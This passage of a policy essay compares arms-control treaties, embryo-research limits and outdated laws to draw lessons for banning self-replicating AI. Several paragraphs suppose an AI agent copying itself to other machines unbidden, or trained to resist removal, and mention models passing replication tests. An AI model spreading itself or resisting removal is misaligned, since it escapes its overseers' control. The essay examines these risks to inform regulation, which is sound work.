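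The talks did help with the first error. Many states now favour a two-tier approach, which prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. The ICRC would ban those that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and restrict the others. A ship's gun that fires at missiles would remain legal under such a rule if its effects were predictable. This improves on a single ban on everything autonomous, although the laser protocol had already made a similar distinction for rangefinders, and states agreed to it without waiting for a war.

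The definition has changed much less. A 2012 Pentagon directive defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and the rolling text of December 2025 uses nearly the same definition. So the expert group did not need to see the weapons in use to describe them, and its long discussion of the description mostly served to get 128 governments to accept it. Seeing the weapons in use did not correct the second error either. The definition still leaves out targeting systems whose proposals a tired officer approves every few seconds, the form of military AI with the most reported use.

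Agreement on human control is also less complete than it sounds, because the words "context appropriate" let each army decide how much control a situation calls for. That may be unavoidable, since a minefield sensor at sea and a drone over a city need different degrees of supervision. But after the conference Thöni said that the next two years of work would clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can only regulate. Making that distinction is the central task of any ban, and states had not finished it after twelve years of discussion.

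The improvements came from repeated meetings of experts and diplomats rather than from the delay itself, and those meetings could also have taken place in a treaty negotiation. The opposing argument is that Russia and the United States joined in partly because the result would not bind them. Some of the imprecision also came from the decision not to negotiate. The chair removed the paragraph on manufacturing because the group could not agree to use treaty language, and nobody had shown that its content was wrong.

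### Whether waiting made a ban harder

Campaigners argued that autonomous weapons would be harder to ban once militaries relied on them. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with two other groups, Carolyn Horn of Amnesty International urged states to open negotiations "before these systems become entrenched in military practice". American policy fits her warning. In 2014 the American delegation said only that it was too soon to choose an outcome. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, notes that the 2025 National Security Strategy promises American dominance in autonomous weapons, and that a Pentagon memo of January 2026 set out a strategy to speed up military AI.

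But other evidence suggests that investment alone does not decide a government's position. Ukraine probably depends on drones more than any other country, and China has a large drone industry, yet the Guardian's report places both among the states that supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one. Ukraine may have calculated that a binding rule would restrain Russia more than itself, or it may have followed its European partners.

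Russia is the clearest difficulty for the entrenchment argument, because it resisted a treaty in 2017 while saying that the weapons did not exist. Its objection came before deployment, so deployment cannot have caused it. Expected military usefulness can explain it better, since governments that thought autonomous weapons might win wars had a reason to keep their options open from the beginning. The fighting in Ukraine strengthened that expectation. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, has described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each government fears limiting its own forces while a less scrupulous enemy does not.

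An early treaty would therefore have faced the same opponents. If the parties had voted on a protocol in 2016, a single objection would have blocked it, as one did in 2026. The states that wanted a ban could have written one outside the convention, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and some observers told Reuters in November 2026 that states should now consider doing so. In 2016, members of such a treaty would have had to give up weapons that hardly any of them had. A treaty written after 2026 would probably start with more signatories, but those that have since bought drones would have to give up more.

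## Biological and chemical weapons: bans written to cover unknown agents

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 had to cover germs and poisons that nobody had made yet, and their drafters defined what was banned mainly by what its owner intended to use it for. Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion. States negotiating over autonomous weapons have instead tried to describe a machine.

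### How the two definitions work

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only the use of gas and germs in war. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect on 26 March 1975 according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, also bans possessing biological weapons. Under Article I, reproduced by the American non-profit NTI, each party promises never to "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" germs or toxins (poisons that living things produce) "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for "prophylactic [disease-preventing], protective or other peaceful purposes". A laboratory may therefore keep a little anthrax to test a vaccine, but not enough to fill bombs.

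Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention does not name any germs. In 1973, a year after states began signing the treaty, biologists in California spliced foreign genes into bacteria for the first time. A list drawn up in 1972 could not have included the organisms this made possible, but Article I covered them without amendment.

The chemical treaty took effect in 1997 and has 193 parties. Under Article II, which the OPCW, the treaty's inspectorate in The Hague, publishes, toxic chemicals are chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". Even then, the exception holds only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. The permitted purposes are:

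- peaceful work such as industry, farming, research and medicine
- protection against chemical weapons
- military uses that do not depend on toxicity, such as rocket fuel
- law enforcement, including riot control

Article II reverses the "sole object" test of the 1899 gas declaration by making a poison illegal unless its holder has it for a permitted purpose.

### A compound on no list

Suppose a chemist at a drug company makes a new compound. In mice, a tiny dose relieves pain and a slightly larger one stops breathing. Because it can kill, the compound is a toxic chemical under Article II from the first day. The company holds two grams to develop a painkiller. That is a medical purpose, and two grams is a reasonable amount for animal tests, so the compound is not a chemical weapon. It is not on any of the treaty's lists, so the company does not have to declare it.

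Later the company's director agrees to supply the two grams to a security service that wants to kill a dissident. The compound is the same, but its intended use now makes it a chemical weapon, even though it has not hurt anybody yet. If the director had instead stored half a tonne and still claimed it was for painkillers, the quantity alone would have broken the rule.

The limit on quantity works well against armies, which need far more poison than a hospital could use, but it does little against assassins, who need less than a research laboratory already has. For such small amounts, an investigator has to prove what the people holding the poison intended.

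Five European governments believe that Russia did something close to this. In the *Joint Statement by the UK, Sweden, France, Germany and The Netherlands* (2026), published by the British foreign ministry (FCDO), they reported finding epibatidine in samples from Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader who died in prison in February 2024. Epibatidine is a toxin found in South American poison dart frogs that chemists can also synthesise, and it is not on any list. The governments concluded that poisoning was highly likely to have caused his death and that Russia had broken both treaties. Russia denies this.

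According to The Insider's *The study had nothing to do with treatment*, a Russian state institute published two papers on epibatidine in 2013 and 2014, one presented as research on a painkiller. Only a few lines of that paper concerned pain relief. Most of it described how the substance poisons animals and how to detect it in blood. The Insider takes this as evidence of a hidden purpose, and it may be. But detecting a poison is also part of protecting people against it, which the treaty allows, so an inspector who read the paper in 2014 would have had no clear violation to report.

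Russia's ambassador to the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, argued that toxins fall under the biological treaty and are therefore outside the OPCW's remit, according to The Insider's Russian-language news report *Россия направила в ОЗХО ноту, в которой отвергает обвинения*. Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives him little support, since it covers toxic chemicals "regardless of their origin or of their method of production". FDD (2026), an American think tank, reads it as covering epibatidine. The convention's lists have also included two natural toxins, ricin and saxitoxin, from the beginning.

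His argument would have a practical effect if other states accepted it, because the OPCW has inspectors and a network of laboratories, and the biological treaty has neither. A state that suspects a breach of the biological treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. In March the Czech Republic (2026) told the OPCW's Executive Council that it supported a request for clarification under the chemical treaty.

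### The schedules and the Novichok agents

The general-purpose criterion makes a poison illegal as a weapon, but it does not identify which factories to inspect, so the chemical treaty also has three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with few or no uses apart from weapons, such as the nerve agent sarin. Schedule 2 chemicals have some peaceful uses, and industry uses Schedule 3 chemicals on a large scale. Governments must declare work with listed chemicals and accept inspections, and the rules are strictest for Schedule 1. A research laboratory is exempt from the Schedule 1 declaration rules only if it makes less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year in total.

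The drafters expected the lists to go out of date. Under *Article XV* of the treaty, an ordinary amendment needs a special conference at which more than half of all parties vote in favour and none votes against. Every party that voted for it must then ratify it, which with 193 parties means at least 97 ratifications. Changing a list is much easier and requires no ratification. The OPCW's Director-General has 60 days to evaluate a proposal, and the 41-member Executive Council must make a recommendation within 90 days of receiving it. If the Council recommends the change and no party objects in the next 90 days, the change is approved. It binds all parties 180 days after the Director-General announces the approval. An unopposed change therefore takes about a year.

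The parties first used this procedure for the Novichoks, a group of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) explains why the original Schedule 1 left them out. Western governments knew about them by the 1990s but did not raise them in the negotiations, because doing so might have exposed intelligence sources and advertised a new class of weapon. The gap came more from secrecy than from ignorance, and a list of dangerous AI abilities might have similar gaps.

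On 4 March 2018, a Novichok nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent living in Salisbury, England, along with his daughter and two police officers. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. The OPCW confirmed the identity of the chemical on 12 April, and it was not on any of the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, according to the decision text that the Government of Canada publishes. In June, Dawn Sturgess sprayed her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle containing the agent and died nine days later.

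| Step | Date | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning in Salisbury | 4 March 2018 | |
| Canada, the Netherlands and the United States propose adding two Novichok families | 25 October 2018 | Nearly 8 months |
| Executive Council recommends the proposal | 14 January 2019 | Under 3 months |
| Russia objects | April 2019 | About 3 months |
| Conference of all parties adopts the change | 27 November 2019 | About 7 months |
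| The change takes effect | 7 June 2020 | Just over 6 months |

The process took 27 months from the poisoning and 19 months from the first proposal. The longest step came before the formal procedure began, while governments gathered information and drafted a text.

Russia had also made a rival proposal, with five groups of chemicals. The Council did not recommend it, because members disagreed about whether the fifth group belonged in Schedule 1. *Chemical arms control and disarmament*, McLeish's chapter in SIPRI's yearbook, reports that Russia dropped that group in September 2019. The conference then adopted both proposals by consensus. The Director-General pointed out in OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019) that no party had to ratify anything. Russia's remaining groups improved the list by adding one more Novichok and two families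 of carbamates, nerve agents that the United States had studied in the Cold War.

Russia's objection delayed the Novichok change by about eight months; without it, the change would have taken effect around October 2019. Russia probably could not have blocked the change permanently, because the OPCW's conference can decide by a two-thirds majority when consensus fails. It did so two days later, when it passed a budget by 106 votes to 19 over Russian and Chinese opposition. In the talks on autonomous weapons, a single objection can stop a proposal.

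A gap in the new list became apparent within three months of the list taking effect. In August 2020, Navalny survived being poisoned with a Novichok. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Bringing “Novichok” nerve agents under control* reports that the molecule apparently had a guanidine branch, whereas the new entries mostly covered agents with an amidine branch. Costanzi and Koblentz had warned in April that the list included only one guanidine compound and omitted its relatives. The attack was still illegal, because Article II covers every Novichok. The gap only meant that laboratories holding that version had no duty to declare it.

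A state with something to hide can still benefit when a site is left off the list that inspectors use. Parties did not have to declare Novichok facilities that they had already dismantled. In April 2018, a month after Britain's accusation, Russia announced that it would demolish the research centre at Shikhany where, according to former Soviet scientists, the agents originated.

### What review conferences have added

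The parties to each treaty meet about every five years to review how it is working. Under the biological treaty, these review conferences have mostly produced agreed interpretations of the text. In 1986 the parties declared that Article I applies to artificially created agents and to synthetic copies of natural toxins. On that interpretation, laboratory-made epibatidine falls under the biological treaty as well as the chemical one, so the five governments could allege that Russia had broken both. In 1996 the parties agreed that the treaty bans using biological weapons, although Article I does not mention use. Later declarations confirmed that the article covers all relevant developments in the life sciences.

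Interpretations of the treaty that the parties agree on need no ratification, and they make it harder for a government to claim that a technique invented after 1972 falls outside the ban. But they require consensus. In 2022 the parties could not agree on a new declaration about what the articles mean, and set up a working group on strengthening the treaty instead.

The chemical treaty's review conferences have stalled more visibly. The Arms Control Association's *Covering the CWC Conference of States Parties and 4th Review Conference* recorded early support at the 2018 meeting for updating the list and for restricting chemicals that act on the central nervous system. But McLeish notes that the conference ended without a final report, mainly because of divisions over chemical attacks in Syria. The 2023 conference also failed to agree on one. The Novichok change succeeded between the two conferences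 because changes to the list go through the Executive Council and the yearly conference, not the review conferences.

### Where the purpose test has failed or is unclear

The Soviet Union was one of three governments that kept the official copies of the biological treaty, and it broke the treaty. Within about two years of signing, it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, but the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth in 1992.

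Making anthrax for weapons was plainly illegal under the treaty's wording, but the drafters had relied on a test of purpose with no means of checking it. Vaccine and drug research gave the programme a believable cover. The chemical treaty, which has inspectors, has done better. The Global Call for AI Red Lines points out that the OPCW has overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes, though the five governments that accused Russia in 2026 suspect it did not declare everything.

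Biological weapons are harder to inspect for than chemical weapons because the quantity of an agent is much weaker evidence of a weapons programme. Bacteria multiply, so a state can keep a few tubes of seed stock and grow a military supply in the same tanks that make vaccines. Governments spent six years negotiating a protocol that included declarations and visits. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put commercial and defence secrets at risk. Governments have not agreed on a verification system since.

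Even with inspectors, people can disagree about which purposes are lawful. Riot control agents, such as tear gas, are unlisted chemicals whose irritating or disabling effects disappear soon after exposure ends. Police may use them, but the treaty's Article I, as NTI reproduces it, bars states from using them "as a method of warfare". In November 2024 the OPCW reported finding the tear gas CS in samples from a Ukrainian front line.

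Incapacitating agents, which make people unconscious or helpless, are more dangerous, and the rules for them are less clear. In October 2002 Russian forces pumped an aerosol of fentanyl-type drugs into a Moscow theatre where militants held more than 800 hostages. The siege ended, but more than 120 hostages died, most of them from the gas. Russia treated this as law enforcement, and Article II does not list the chemicals police may use. In 2021, 19 years later, the OPCW's conference decided that spraying such drugs as an aerosol is not a lawful form of law enforcement. The vote was 85 to 10, with 33 abstentions, and Russia opposed the decision.

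### Whether a purpose test would work for AI

A purpose test would suit cases of deliberate misuse. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* argues that an AI system's capabilities are sources of risk rather than risks in themselves, because the harm also depends on who uses them and against what. Chlorine, likewise, disinfects drinking water and is not on any schedule, but it becomes a chemical weapon when somebody releases it to kill. Under the Global Call's replication wording, a criminal's order to an agent might count as human authorisation. A rule modelled on Article II would close that loophole, because nobody could present breaking into strangers' computers as a permitted purpose.

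The Global Call's example on weapons of mass destruction already rules out AI systems that violate the two treaties. The campaign also cites a March 2026 OPCW report that began to list ways people might misuse AI in connection with chemical weapons. The OPCW could start on this without a new treaty because the existing ban applies equally to poisons designed by software.

A definition based on human intention would not cover replication that nobody intended. An agent might, for example, copy itself to another machine because a copy would help it finish a task that someone had set for ordinary reasons. The chemical treaty leaves out accidents in the same way. In December 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Even if the treaty had existed then, it would not have applied, because the company held the gas to make pesticide. Governments deal with such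 accidents through industrial safety law, which puts duties on the operator regardless of intent. An AI system that spread by accident would be closer to the Bhopal leak than to the chlorine attack at Ypres, although the gas at Bhopal dispersed and the copies might persist.

Drafters could try to apply the test to the system's own goals. But developers cannot yet reliably read a model's goals from its weights, so an inspector would have even less evidence than one judging a chemist's intentions.

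The biological treaty's phrase "no justification" may be more useful because it depends on whether the holder can explain the thing itself, rather than on what the holder privately wants. A developer might have to justify, for instance, an agent trained to resist removal from other people's machines or a replication test on internet-connected servers, and there are few good reasons for either. But any developer can justify the general computer skills that also let a model copy itself, so a ban on everything without a justification would catch some reckless projects and miss most of the models that could replicate. Limits on quantity would not help much either, since one copy of a model, like one tube of bacteria, can quickly become thousands.

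Drafters could more easily borrow the chemical treaty's two layers, a broad ban and a technical list that parties can change without ratification. Segerie proposes something similar, a technical body that would set and revise the threshold for replication. The slow pace of such changes would be a problem for AI. An unopposed change to the chemical lists takes about a year, and the Novichok change took 19 months from the first proposal. Anthropic's models went from usually failing Palisade's replication test to usually passing it in nine months. The Novichok delay did limited damage because the treaty's broad ban had already made all of them illegal as weapons. A broad AI ban based on purpose would give the same protection against criminals, but only the list would cover an agent that spread without being told to.

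## Human embryo research: limits set before scientists could reach them

The drafters of the chemical and biological weapons treaties avoided naming the poisons and germs they banned, but governments that wanted to control research on human embryos set a specific time limit. Under the 14-day rule, scientists may not grow a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. When the British Parliament made this law in 1990, no laboratory could keep an embryo alive that long.

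### Why 14 days

The birth of Louise Brown in England in 1978, after in vitro fertilisation (IVF), proved that doctors could create human embryos outside the body. The next year an advisory board to the American health department cautiously supported research on such embryos, on the condition that nobody kept one alive beyond 14 days, when an embryo finishes implanting in the womb. At the time it was hard to keep embryos alive at all, and 14 days seemed more than enough for any experiment, according to *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?*.

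Britain appointed its own committee in 1982 under the philosopher Mary Warnock. In its 1984 report, the committee declined to say when human life begins. *The beginning of becoming a human* explains that it asked a more practical question instead: up to what stage could destroying an embryo be justified? Three members opposed all research on embryos, but the majority accepted it up to 14 days. The majority's scientific reasons came largely from the embryologist Anne McLaren, according to *Legal protections for in vitro embryos in Paraguay and comparative contexts*.

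The limit depends on the primitive streak, a line of cells that appears on about the 14th or 15th day and is the first sign of the body's head-to-tail axis. Cells then move through the streak to form the three layers from which all the organs grow. Until the streak appears, an embryo can split into twins or fuse with another embryo. Afterwards it normally can't, so the committee could argue that no single individual existed before the streak appeared. The brain and nerves develop later, so the limit also left a margin before an embryo could feel pain.

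Inspectors could also look for the streak under a microscope. Because embryos develop at slightly different speeds, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 required research to stop at 14 days or when the streak appeared, whichever came first. According to *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?*, the Act made it a crime to keep an embryo alive for longer, and an American expert panel endorsed the same limit in 1994. *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* notes that almost every country that expressly permits embryo research now has a version of this limit.

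### What changed in 2016

The limit restrained almost nobody for its first 25 years, because laboratories rarely kept embryos alive for much more than a week, about the age at which they would implant in the womb. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses British embryo research, called the limit "in one sense theoretical" in a 2022 discussion paper, *The regulation of scientific developments part 2*.

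In May 2016 teams at the University of Cambridge and at Rockefeller University in New York reported growing embryos for much longer, 12 to 13 days according to *The change of definitions in a multidisciplinary landscape*. The embryos attached to the laboratory dish and began to organise themselves without any tissue from a mother. Both teams then ended their experiments. The law required the Cambridge team to stop, but the New York team did so only to respect an international norm, according to *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies*.

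Laboratories in many countries follow the guidelines of the International Society for Stem Cell Research, which had prohibited growing human embryos beyond 14 days. In its 2021 edition, the society dropped this prohibition. It asked national academies, funders and regulators to discuss a longer limit with the public, and allowed review committees to consider individual projects where the law and public opinion permitted them. Some bioethicists objected that the society had removed one limit without setting another.

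In 2024 the HFEA recommended that Parliament extend the British limit. Scientists would apply case by case to grow embryos for up to 28 days, according to *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*, a report by the Progress Educational Trust, a charity that supports the change. Parliament would also have to change the part of the rule that refers to the primitive streak, since an embryo grown past day 14 would still break it.

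Supporters of a 28-day limit also point to a visible marker. Briefly's *Human embryo research* summarises their argument that by then the neural tube, which later becomes the brain and spinal cord, has closed, but neurons and sensations have not yet arisen. Researchers can study some later stages in tissue from terminated pregnancies, so the period from two to four weeks is the hardest to observe.

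Changing the limit means reopening the whole Act, which PET says happens rarely. Parliament has substantially revised the Act only once, in 2008. The HFEA therefore wants the power to extend the limit for particular projects. This would resemble the chemical treaty's lists, which governments can change without ratifying the treaty again.

The House of Lords debated the adequacy of the law on 4 June 2026, according to Mondaq's *House Of Lords Debate On Fertility Treatment Regulation*, but Parliament has not changed the 14-day limit. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British advisory body, has been reviewing the options. Its *Reviewing the 14-day rule* describes workshops and interviews with about 200 people and a citizens' summit of up to 110, none of whom would vote on the rule. The council first planned to publish its findings in summer 2026, but the minutes of *14-day rule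 for Human Embryo Research Public Dialogue Oversight Group Meeting 5* (2026) give autumn as the new date.

On 10 November 2026 the Dutch Senate voted by 38 to 35 to let scientists create embryos for research. Previously, they had to rely on embryos left over from IVF. Those embryos were already too old to show what happens in the first hours after fertilisation, according to Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026). The new law keeps the 14-day limit.

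### Embryo models and the definition of an embryo

The 1990 Act's definition of an embryo has caused trouble, as has its 14-day limit. The Act originally defined an embryo as one "where fertilisation is complete". Six years later scientists in Scotland cloned Dolly the sheep without fertilisation, by placing the nucleus of an adult cell in an egg whose own nucleus they had removed. In November 2001 an English judge accepted a campaign group's argument that a human embryo made this way would fall outside the Act, and therefore outside the 14-day limit.

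Parliament passed an emergency law within weeks to stop anyone placing a cloned embryo in a woman's womb. Higher courts then reversed the ruling, holding that Parliament had meant to protect live human embryos however scientists made them. The 2008 revision dropped the reference to complete fertilisation. The Act now defines an embryo as "a live human embryo", which closes the gap by leaving the word "embryo" almost undefined.

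Stem-cell-based embryo models have raised the question again. Stem cells can turn into many kinds of tissue, and under the right conditions they arrange themselves into structures that resemble an early embryo, without an egg or sperm. In 2021 two teams reported models of an embryo about five days old, and in 2023 other groups reported models that resembled embryos of about two weeks. The 14-day limit fits these models poorly because they have no day of fertilisation to count from. The streak limit also fits poorly, because some models imitate the stage at which the streak forms without passing through the earlier ones.

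Whether a model is legally an embryo depends on the country. Australian law covers any process that starts the organised development of a human entity with the potential to reach the primitive streak stage. On that basis, the regulator decided in 2021 that one team's models were embryos and that the team needed a licence. Dutch law covers cells that have the capacity to grow into a human being, which present models are not thought to have. The direct way to test for that capacity would be to place a model in a womb, which scientific guidelines forbid. Inspectors who want to know whether an AI system could spread across the internet face a similar difficulty, because a realistic test could cause the harm they want to prevent.

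British researchers generally treat the models as outside the Act. In 2024 the University of Cambridge and the Progress Educational Trust issued a voluntary code under which a committee reviews each project. The code sets no single limit in days, because models of the same age may represent quite different stages of development. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics has recommended a legal framework for the models, and its *Impact Report 2024* describes this as one of its most substantial pieces of work. In *The special status of the embryo 40 years after the Warnock report*, Peter Thompson, the HFEA's chief executive, lists the models among three subjects under review and argues that the law needs more flexibility.

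The international stem cell society has moved faster. In 2021 it required full review only for "integrated" models, which imitate the whole embryo, including the tissues that support it in the womb. By 2025 it had dropped this distinction and asked for oversight of all three-dimensional models. It also forbade growing any model to the point where it might survive as a baby. The society could revise its rules this quickly because it did not need a legislature's approval, but it cannot prosecute a laboratory that ignores them.

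### Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its convention on biomedicine for signature in Oviedo, Spain, in April 1997. Article 13 allows changes to a person's genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if the aim is not to change the genome of any descendants. Scientists could not then edit a chosen gene in a human embryo with any precision. CRISPR-Cas9, the gene-editing tool that made this practical, arrived 15 years later.

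The article has lasted because its drafters did not name a technique, whereas the European rules on modified plants depend partly on the method used. The article covers CRISPR and any successor, but not treatments that unintentionally alter a patient's sperm or eggs.

The convention's weakness is that only about 30 states have ratified it. Britain never signed, because it thought the restrictions on embryo research were too tight, and Germany didn't sign, partly because it thought other protections were too weak. China is not a party, so Article 13 had no legal force there when the Chinese researcher He Jiankui revealed in 2018 that two girls had been born from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019 under domestic law.

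His experiment confirmed the drafters' worry about safety. CRISPR-Cas9 cuts both strands of DNA, and several studies in human embryos found large unintended changes, possibly including the loss of a whole chromosome, according to Hunt's *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (2026). In 2019 a group of prominent scientists called for a worldwide moratorium on births of gene-edited babies for a fixed period, perhaps five years.

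The Oviedo Convention requires its provisions to be examined periodically in light of new science. After the births, the Council of Europe's bioethics committee re-examined Article 13 and concluded in 2021 that the conditions for changing it had not been met. In 2022 it issued clarifications, including on how the article applies to research, but the ban did not change.

Opinion on heritable editing had begun to divide before He's announcement. Williams reported in *Bioethics Council* that four months earlier, in July 2018, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics had concluded that the practice could be permissible in some circumstances, though it did not ask for an immediate change in British law. In July 2026 two studies described editing embryos with base editing, which changes one letter of DNA at a time. Amander Clark, a developmental biologist in Los Angeles who was not involved in the studies,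 told Hunt that six years earlier she had thought the idea "a non-starter". Scientists still see serious obstacles, and about 70 countries prohibit the practice. If editing becomes safe, defenders of Article 13 will have to rely on their other reasons, such as the fear that parents will select children's traits.

The article may hold back a useful treatment, mitochondrial donation. Doctors combine the parents' nuclear DNA with a donor's egg, so the child does not inherit the mother's faulty mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. Daughters pass the donor's mitochondria on to their own children, so a country bound by Article 13 could find it hard to permit the treatment. Britain legalised it in 2015, and in 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported eight births.

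### The UN declaration on cloning

In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems and listed human cloning among the technologies society had already put on hold. Governments tried to ban human cloning by treaty but failed.

In 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty to ban reproductive cloning, which means producing a baby with the same genes as an existing person. Hardly any government defended the practice. But the United States, Costa Rica and many others wanted the treaty to ban cloning embryos for research as well, which Britain, Belgium and China opposed. In November 2003 a UN committee voted by 80 to 79 to postpone the discussion. The two sides never agreed on a treaty, and on 8 March 2005 the General Assembly adopted the non-binding Declaration on Human Cloning by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions.

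The declaration asks governments to outlaw every kind of human cloning "inasmuch as" it conflicts with human dignity and the protection of human life. That phrase could mean "because", which would condemn all cloning, or "to the extent that", which would let each government decide which forms conflict. Christianity Today reported that Jeanne Head of the National Right to Life Committee, an American anti-abortion group, thought the declaration told the world that destroying embryos for experiments was intolerable. Britain voted against the declaration and continued to license research cloning.

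In 2004 a South Korean team led by Hwang Woo-suk claimed to have obtained stem cells from a cloned human embryo, and supporters of research cloning cited the result as proof of its promise. Investigators later found that Hwang had fabricated the result, and nobody obtained such cells until 2013. The episode supports the claim that governments judge benefits badly when a technology is new. It does not weaken the case for the narrower ban on cloning babies, because that case did not depend on Hwang's data.

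No one has produced a confirmed human clone. The declaration contributed little to this, since many countries had banned reproductive cloning under their own laws and animal experiments had shown how often cloned pregnancies fail. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 reconstructed eggs. The governments that insisted on also banning research cloning lost a binding treaty on reproductive cloning that they might well have obtained. Campaigners for AI red lines run the same risk if they attach a contested ban, such as one on any model able to copy itself, to a ban that most governments already accept.

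### Trust gained and knowledge lost

The best evidence that the 14-day limit helped science comes from votes in the British Parliament. In 1985, before there was any statutory limit, the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 to approve in principle a bill that would have effectively ended embryo research, but the bill ran out of time. In April 1990, when the proposed law included a 14-day limit and a regulator, members voted 364 to 193 to let research continue. The limit was only one cause of the change, since scientists and patients had campaigned hard in between and doctors had just reported the first pregnancies after testing embryos for inherited disease. But the likely alternative to the limit was a total ban, and critics who point to the research the limit prevented should compare it with what a ban would have prevented.

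The limit also seems to have prepared the public for a careful extension. BBC Science Focus' *Public supports 14 day embryo research limit extension* describes a consultation in which participants spent 15 hours on the subject and met scientists, ethicists and people who had donated embryos. Most supported extending or modifying the limit if the new law was robust and regulation was strict. Their views may not represent those of people who have not considered the question.

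Until 2016 the 14-day limit directly held back almost no research, because nobody could have done the experiments it prohibited. Sarah Norcross, the director of PET, argues that the limit also dissuades researchers from projects that approach 14 days, and that a longer limit would make better use of the embryos patients donate. Since 2016 the loss to research has been harder to dismiss. According to a briefing by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, many scientists think that studying later embryos could help them understand pregnancy loss and congenital disorders. Nobody can say how much they would have learned without the limit. Embryo models may fill part of the gap, but scientists need real embryos of the same age to check the models' accuracy.

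Opponents of an extension doubt that a limit means much if legislators move it once scientists can reach it. Right To Life UK, a campaign group, warned that the HFEA's proposals could bring the greatest changes to the law on embryos since 2008. In the Dutch debate, Senator Ilse Bezaan feared a knock-on effect, according to Aleteia's *Les Pays-Bas autorisent la création d’embryons humains pour la recherche* (2026). The opponents have a point about the reasoning, because an embryo could no longer become twins after about 14 days in 2024, just as in 1984, and only the technique had changed. Thompson accepts that scientific possibility is not a sufficient reason to change the law. Advocates of a 28-day limit have to show that the beginnings of sensation matter more than the loss of twinning, a moral argument that Warnock's critics and supporters could have had in 1984.

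The embryo rule was in place long before its first real test, but it is an imperfect model for AI because its drafters had advantages that a ban on self-replicating AI would lack. They restricted the act of keeping an embryo past a certain day, so the Cambridge and New York teams could develop the technique and still comply. They could also tie the number of days to a biological event. British scientists need a licence and a supply of donated embryos, most of which come from clinics that the HFEA already inspects, whereas anyone with a suitable computer can download an open-weight model.

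## Laws overtaken by their subject: email, gene-edited crops and general-purpose AI

The claim about definitions is the best supported of those behind the prematurity objection, and much of the evidence for it comes from ordinary legislation. Cloning made Britain's definition of an embryo inadequate within a few years. An American law on email and a European directive on modified organisms also came to cover things their drafters had not pictured. The European Union had to add a new category to its AI Act before the Act passed.

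### Email older than 180 days

Under the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, American investigators need a search warrant to make a provider hand over an email it has stored for 180 days or less. For an older email, the statute requires only a subpoena or a court order that is easier to obtain than a warrant.

It was reasonable in 1986 for the statute to give weaker protection to email stored for more than six months. Storage was expensive and people downloaded their mail to their own computers, so a message still on the provider's machine after that long looked abandoned. In 2004 Google began offering a gigabyte of free storage, and people started to keep years of correspondence online. The statute then gave the weakest protection to email that people had chosen to keep.

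In 2010 a federal appeals court ruled in United States v. Warshak that the Constitution requires a warrant for the contents of email, whatever its age, but the ruling was binding in only four states. The House of Representatives voted 419 to 0 in April 2016 to drop the 180-day distinction, and passed the change again in 2017, but neither bill passed the Senate. An outdated rule, like a technology, can gain users who defend it. One opponent of the change was the Securities and Exchange Commission, a financial regulator that can issue subpoenas but cannot obtain criminal warrants.

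The Act's definition of an electronic communication covers almost any transfer of writing, images, sounds or data, and it extended easily to webmail and messaging apps. However, the Act's 180-day threshold for stored email became outdated.

### Gene editing and the method of making a plant

The EU's 2001 directive treats an organism as genetically modified if people have altered its genes in a way that does not occur naturally. It exempts some methods, including mutagenesis, in which breeders cause mutations and keep the useful plants. Breeders had done this with radiation and chemicals for decades.

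Breeders can use CRISPR to produce one chosen mutation. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the directive covered organisms made by such new techniques, because only methods with a long safety record were exempt. A plant with a single edited gene therefore needed a full risk assessment, while wheat that radiation had altered at random in many places needed no special approval.

Critics of the ruling see it as a clear case of science overtaking a law. The French farmers' union that brought the case could answer that the directive had worked, because it required methods without a safety record to be examined. The directive's definition did cover gene editing. Whether it should have is a dispute about risk that better drafting in 2001 would not have settled.

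Fixing the law will have taken ten years. According to the European Commission, governments asked for a study in November 2019 and received it in April 2021. The Commission proposed a new law in July 2023, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments, adopted it on 17 June 2026. It entered into force in July, but edited plants remain under the old rules until it starts to apply on 17 July 2028. The Commission still has to write the rules for checking which plants qualify, and collected comments on them until 28 September 2026.

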